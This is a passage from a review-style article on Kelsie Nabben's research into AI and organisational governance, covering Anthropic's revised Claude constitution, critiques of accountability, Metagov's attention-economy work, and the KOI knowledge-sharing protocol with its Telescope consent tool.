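Anthropic's method has changed considerably since Nabben wrote. Its 2023 constitution was a short set of principles from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company's model, Claude, had trouble applying these guidelines to new situations. Anthropic released a replacement in January 2026, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* as a move away from a simple list. Gilad Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*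 (2026) that the new document is 79 pages long.

Anthropic said in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it was now thoroughly explaining its intentions, and the reasons behind them, to the model. It still uses the constitution directly in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that this includes generating training examples and ranking answers, and that some absolute limits remain, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic seems not to have replaced the document since. The text on its website in late November 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

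Nabben's description of constitutional AI as a list of rules for narrow interpretation is therefore out of date, at least for Anthropic. Her point about accountability has held up much better. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, makes a very similar complaint in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objecting that Anthropic gives directions to its model but offers users no assurance of protection and no way to object. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, want Anthropic to cite the UN's principles on business and human rights.

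Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the document. In Bovens's terms, this provides an account but not a forum that can impose consequences. BlockScience had something closer to such a forum, although that forum was also part of the organisation it was supposed to check.

### How far the evidence goes

The study gives a convincing account of how a small company made decisions about a chatbot. Nabben saw the arguments as they happened, and she reports embarrassing failures that a company blog might have left out. But she did contract work for BlockScience and had suggested the chat interface herself. The introduction discloses the contract work, but the formal statement at the end declares no competing interest, so a reader who checked only that statement would miss her ties to the company.

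Nabben also claims that people can govern language models effectively in settings like this one, but she gives less evidence for this. She doesn't report the bot's error rate, how often staff used it, how often its citations supported its answers, or whether any of these improved after the policy. Even having staff mark the bot's answers to the same fifty questions before and after each change would have helped. The company's procedures for misuse look sensible, but she doesn't describe a case in which it had to use them. The experiment barely tested them, because KMS-GPT could only answer questions and its answers were for internal testing. An agent that votes or spends money would test them more, since it can do damage before anyone reads its output.

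OpenAI's role is another weakness. BlockScience couldn't inspect GPT-4's code, and its privacy arrangements depended on OpenAI not changing its policies on queries and stored data. Yet Nabben's map of the system lists only BlockScience and its team members as stakeholders. OpenAI appears as the model's supplier and an external cost, although its model wrote the answers. By her own definition, OpenAI surely helped to constitute the system, and BlockScience had very little power to hold it to account. The team recognised at least the technical dependence. When it revived the bot as "Project Goldfish", it tried other models, including Mistral, and changed the name to KMS-LLM.

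It is too early to credit the study with much influence. Bombaerts (2026) also argues that a language model's morality belongs to the whole social and technical system and that training alone can't install it. But Bombaerts bases this argument on Niklas Luhmann's theory of social systems, and the resemblance doesn't show that Nabben's work prompted it.

Nabben doubted that the approach would work at larger scales, and thought its lessons would be very difficult to apply to a global system. BlockScience had a clear purpose, a small staff and managers who could enforce a decision. With several organisations involved, people would find it harder to agree on what the model was for, check how it behaved and impose consequences. She sees this as a reason to prefer smaller, local models, but it also means that her study offers much less help with the general-purpose chatbots most people use. The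 team later planned to test part of the problem by connecting its system with one that another organisation would run.

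## Work with Metagov on shared knowledge and AI

Metagov, a research network Nabben had taken part in since at least 2021, was the next organisation to run a version of BlockScience's system. The system was harder to try there because people choose how much to participate.

### Metagov and Nabben's part in it

Metagov grew out of a 2019 seminar at Harvard Law School called "Governing Virtual Worlds". Joshua Tan, the teaching assistant, and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, took the idea to Lawrence Lessig, who taught the class, and De Filippi, another guest lecturer. By Metagov's account, it became an independent non-profit in January 2020 with those four as its first board. The founders were interested in how a platform's design limits the ways its users can govern themselves. If a chat application lets only a group's creator remove people, for example, the members can elect a moderator but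 can't give that person the power to remove anyone.

Anyone can ask to join by filling in a survey. They then receive an invitation to the network's Slack and to orientation calls. The weekly seminar is open to the public. Paid membership is optional and costs students $20 a year, according to Metagov's *Membership (Student)*. Members help decide how to spend the money.

Metagov's *People*, a directory from January 2025, lists Nabben as a "Research Contributor", De Filippi as a research director, and Zargham and Schneider as board members. The newest listing, Metagov's *Computer-Aided Ethnography using Telescope, Obsidian, and KOI*, includes her among the Metagov researchers who gave a demonstration on 1 April 2026. Neither suggests that she has a salaried job at Metagov. Her employer, RMIT, is one of Metagov's funders.

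Her joint publications show more clearly what she does there. Zargham has worked with her on nearly all of this research, starting with the Gitcoin study. In 2022 they published a paper with Rennie, De Filippi and three others on a more participatory way to study blockchain governance. David Sisson, a BlockScience engineer on the team behind Metagov's knowledge system, worked with Nabben, Zargham and a fourth author on a 2024 paper about data sharing. She and Zargham also wrote a paper with Schneider and Ronen Tamari on attention.

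### A science of DAOs, and a shortage of attention

The largest of these collaborations is *Open Problems in DAOs*, which has 29 authors. Tan and colleagues wanted researchers outside blockchain to take DAOs seriously as a subject. A DAO runs some of its rules as code and leaves detailed records, so researchers can try out a change and see the effects. Because smart contracts are general-purpose tools, a DAO could also, in principle, copy the structure of a company or a cooperative, and a finding about one might apply to the other.

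One of their problems is privacy. ConstitutionDAO raised money to bid for a copy of the US Constitution, but its treasury was public, so rival bidders could see how much it had. Tan and colleagues suggest using cryptography to hide donations until an auction is over. They also warn that secret votes can make a decision look less legitimate, and that a hidden cartel could buy votes.

This argument appears in the computer science chapter, and Nabben is not among the eight contributors named for it. The general call for academics to work with people who build DAOs is much closer to her own practice. The survey leaves open whether DAOs will become the future of organisations.

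Nabben's part in *Online Governance Surfaces and Attention Economies* (Schneider, Nabben and colleagues, 2025) is easier to identify because the paper has only four authors. It treats people's attention as a resource that a group can run out of. In *New Paper*, Nabben explained that existing frameworks, including Elinor Ostrom's rules for managing shared resources, gave too little attention to how groups engage people and keep them engaged.

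Suppose a DAO receives 40 proposals a week and each takes 20 minutes to read. A member who reads them all needs more than 13 hours. If a small panel picks out the five most important, everyone else needs less than two hours, but the panel controls what they see. DAOstack, one of the paper's three cases, similarly separated sorting proposals from voting on them. It also tried to pay people for their attention.

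The paper offers five questions about such choices, which P2P Foundation's *Criteria for Analyzing the Governance of Attention in Online Communities* reproduces. They cover what kinds of participation need attention, what processes direct it, what information people have, what they gain or lose by taking part, and how past results affect where they look next. According to the paper's discussion of information, AI could save members a lot of reading but might rest on assumptions they can't inspect. Gitcoin DAO's scorecards had a simpler version of this problem, because somebody had to choose what to measure.

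Treating these questions as a test of good governance would ask too much of them, since they mainly help a designer notice trade-offs.

The authors also had first-hand knowledge of some of their cases. Metagov's directory lists Tamari under DAOstack, and Nabben and Zargham had done fieldwork at Gitcoin DAO.

### From BlockScience's tool to Metagov's

Metagov had trouble keeping track of its own knowledge. *Developing a Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure* (Bruns, 2025) reports a talk by Brooke Ann Coco, a doctoral candidate at RMIT who studies the network. Metagov's discussions and documents were scattered across several platforms. An earlier database, Govbase, had outgrown its technology and become a "data swamp", partly because nobody was responsible for maintaining it.

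Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure (KOI) is a protocol that lets groups refer to and share knowledge without putting it all in one central system. BlockScience's *Welcome to the KOI project!* describes three versions of KOI. The first was the company's internal knowledge system, which powered KMS-GPT. The second was Metagov's version, KOI Pond, which ran as one large program. For the third, BlockScience and RMIT began splitting the system into separate programs that different groups could run and connect.

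BlockScience justified this work partly with Nabben's idea of self-infrastructuring, arguing that small groups should be able to run tools that suit their own values. BMann Consulting's *Knowledge Networks and the Politics of Protocols* quotes the argument at length and is sympathetic, but objects that much of it just describes open-source software. It adds that decisions about such tools often depend on who can pay for development, which is a fair challenge because the project relies on research grants and one engineering firm.

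Metagov held a seminar on its version in August 2024. In *Introducing KOI*, Coco, Miller and colleagues (2024) planned to discuss which messages the system could access and how people could opt in or out.

### How KOI passes knowledge between groups

Each item in KOI, such as a document or a Slack message, has a reference identifier. Like a library call number, it identifies the item without revealing its contents. Someone who has the identifier can ask for the item, but the group that holds the item can refuse.

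Nodes are the programs that store and exchange these items. Suppose Metagov wants to share a guide to running elections with BlockScience. Metagov's node sends a "new" signal with the guide's identifier. BlockScience's node can first request a short description, which contains the version's timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the guide's contents, and then request the full text if needed. Metagov's node sends "update" when somebody at Metagov corrects a mistake in the guide, and "forget" if Metagov withdraws it.

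BlockScience's *KOI-net Protocol Specification Draft v1.0* states that these signals are messages, not commands. The simplest node copies another node's actions, deleting an item when it receives "forget". But each group decides how its own node reacts, so groups can cooperate without giving up control of their systems, and one group can't force another to delete anything.

### The case for building the loop

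In *Building the Loop*, Rennie, Nabben and colleagues (2026) hope KOI will enable what they call artificial organisational intelligence, an organisation's capacity to make its knowledge "legible and governable". That knowledge includes its routines, rules and boundaries, and things its members know how to do but have never written down. A person could then ask an organisation a question instead of asking its representative, and organisations could talk to each other through AI. The paper does not propose replacing organisations with a machine.

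The unwritten knowledge is the hardest part. They cite Julian Orr's study of Xerox technicians, who shared repair expertise by telling stories that never reached the official databases. A chatbot searching those databases would have missed them. An ethnographer who had heard the stories could write them up, link them to the relevant records and set rules for who may use them.

The paper's main argument is about the "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an automated system does. Drawing on the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein, Rennie and colleagues object that this person can become a token safeguard while the system's designers escape attention. They write that human oversight rarely corrects algorithmic bias. They would rather ask who chose the information, set the permissions and decided how people and software pass work to each other. "Building the loop" means designing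 all of this deliberately and letting the group govern it.

For example, a foundation might use a model to rank 200 grant applications and ask a staff member to approve the list. If the model's input left out a serious complaint about one applicant, the staff member probably won't notice the omission. The foundation would do better to decide beforehand which records the model can search, who can correct them and who can change those rules.

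This is a good argument for starting earlier but a weaker one for dropping the final check, because a model can misread a complete set of records and somebody still has to be able to stop it. Rennie and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't answer questions of liability or regulation. But it gives Nabben's view of AI as a constituted system a more practical form, because a group can write some of its decisions about access into the software.

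### Withdrawing a Slack post

Their working example is Telescope, a consent tool that began in Rennie's research on blockchain communities. When someone in a Slack or Discord group thinks a message would interest the researchers, they add a telescope emoji to it. A bot then privately tells the message's author about the research and asks permission to use the message. If the author agrees, the bot adds the message to the dataset and displays it in a dedicated channel.

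In early trials, single messages were hard to interpret without their context, so the team connected Telescope to KOI and to Obsidian, a note-taking program. An approved message now goes into the ethnographer's Obsidian notes, where the ethnographer can add comments and links. They can also send annotated notes back to the group and choose whether colleagues, the whole community or a language model may see them.

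In one case, a Metagov contributor approved a Slack post, changed their mind shortly afterwards, and selected "Revoke" on the bot's message. The system sent a deletion signal with the post's identifier, and the plugin removed the post from the ethnographer's notes. The identifier and a record of the deletion remained, so the researchers could tell that a post had been removed but couldn't read it in the notes. The original post stayed in Metagov's Slack, where the contributor still wanted people to read it.

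This is better than a consent form that a participant signs once and forgets. It also shows that a group's own software can apply a rule from outside the group, in this case a university's ethics requirement. Rennie and colleagues go further and write that the infrastructure enforces such decisions in real time, but here that depended on the ethnographer's software following the signal. Another node could ignore it, and a deletion can't remove a screenshot or an answer that a model has already given.

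### Why the researchers build what they study

Most of the authors have a direct stake in these tools. Zargham runs BlockScience, which designed KOI. Luke Miller develops software at both BlockScience and Metagov, and is listed as an author for his work on the systems rather than for writing the text. The research is part of an ADM+S project on automated knowledge, with BlockScience and Metagov as partners.

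They give practical reasons for working this way. Members of online communities often use pseudonyms, come and go, and spread their discussions over many platforms, so one person taking notes will miss a lot. Watching people without their knowledge also raises problems of consent. Their other reason is that ethnographers always influence the groups they study. Putting their notes into a shared system makes some of that influence visible and lets participants correct it.

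That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't make the builders good judges of whether the tool is worth having. A group that dislikes being recorded may avoid the tool, and its members would be hard to find among the approved messages.

### What works so far

The basic software exists, and KOI nodes for Slack, Telescope and Obsidian are available on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The Revoke case shows that consent can follow a message from one program to another. Metagov also connected an early version to ChatGPT, although Rennie and colleagues note that OpenAI's training still influenced the answers and that a group could use a different model, including one of its own.

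The paper's larger claims are still proposals. It describes how a chatbot might use an ethnographer's notes to answer questions, or how an AI agent might follow live updates to help with a budget, but it reports no results from either. It also doesn't measure whether KOI helps people find better answers, or whether it makes cooperation easy enough for small organisations to compete with large ones. By August 2025, Metagov had paused its community calls about KOI.

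Regen Network's *KOI Governance & Naming Conventions*, from April 2025, sets out naming rules for its own KOI, intended for both teams and AI agents. Shared naming rules would make it easier for Regen's own people to find things, but they don't show that its system can exchange knowledge with Metagov's.
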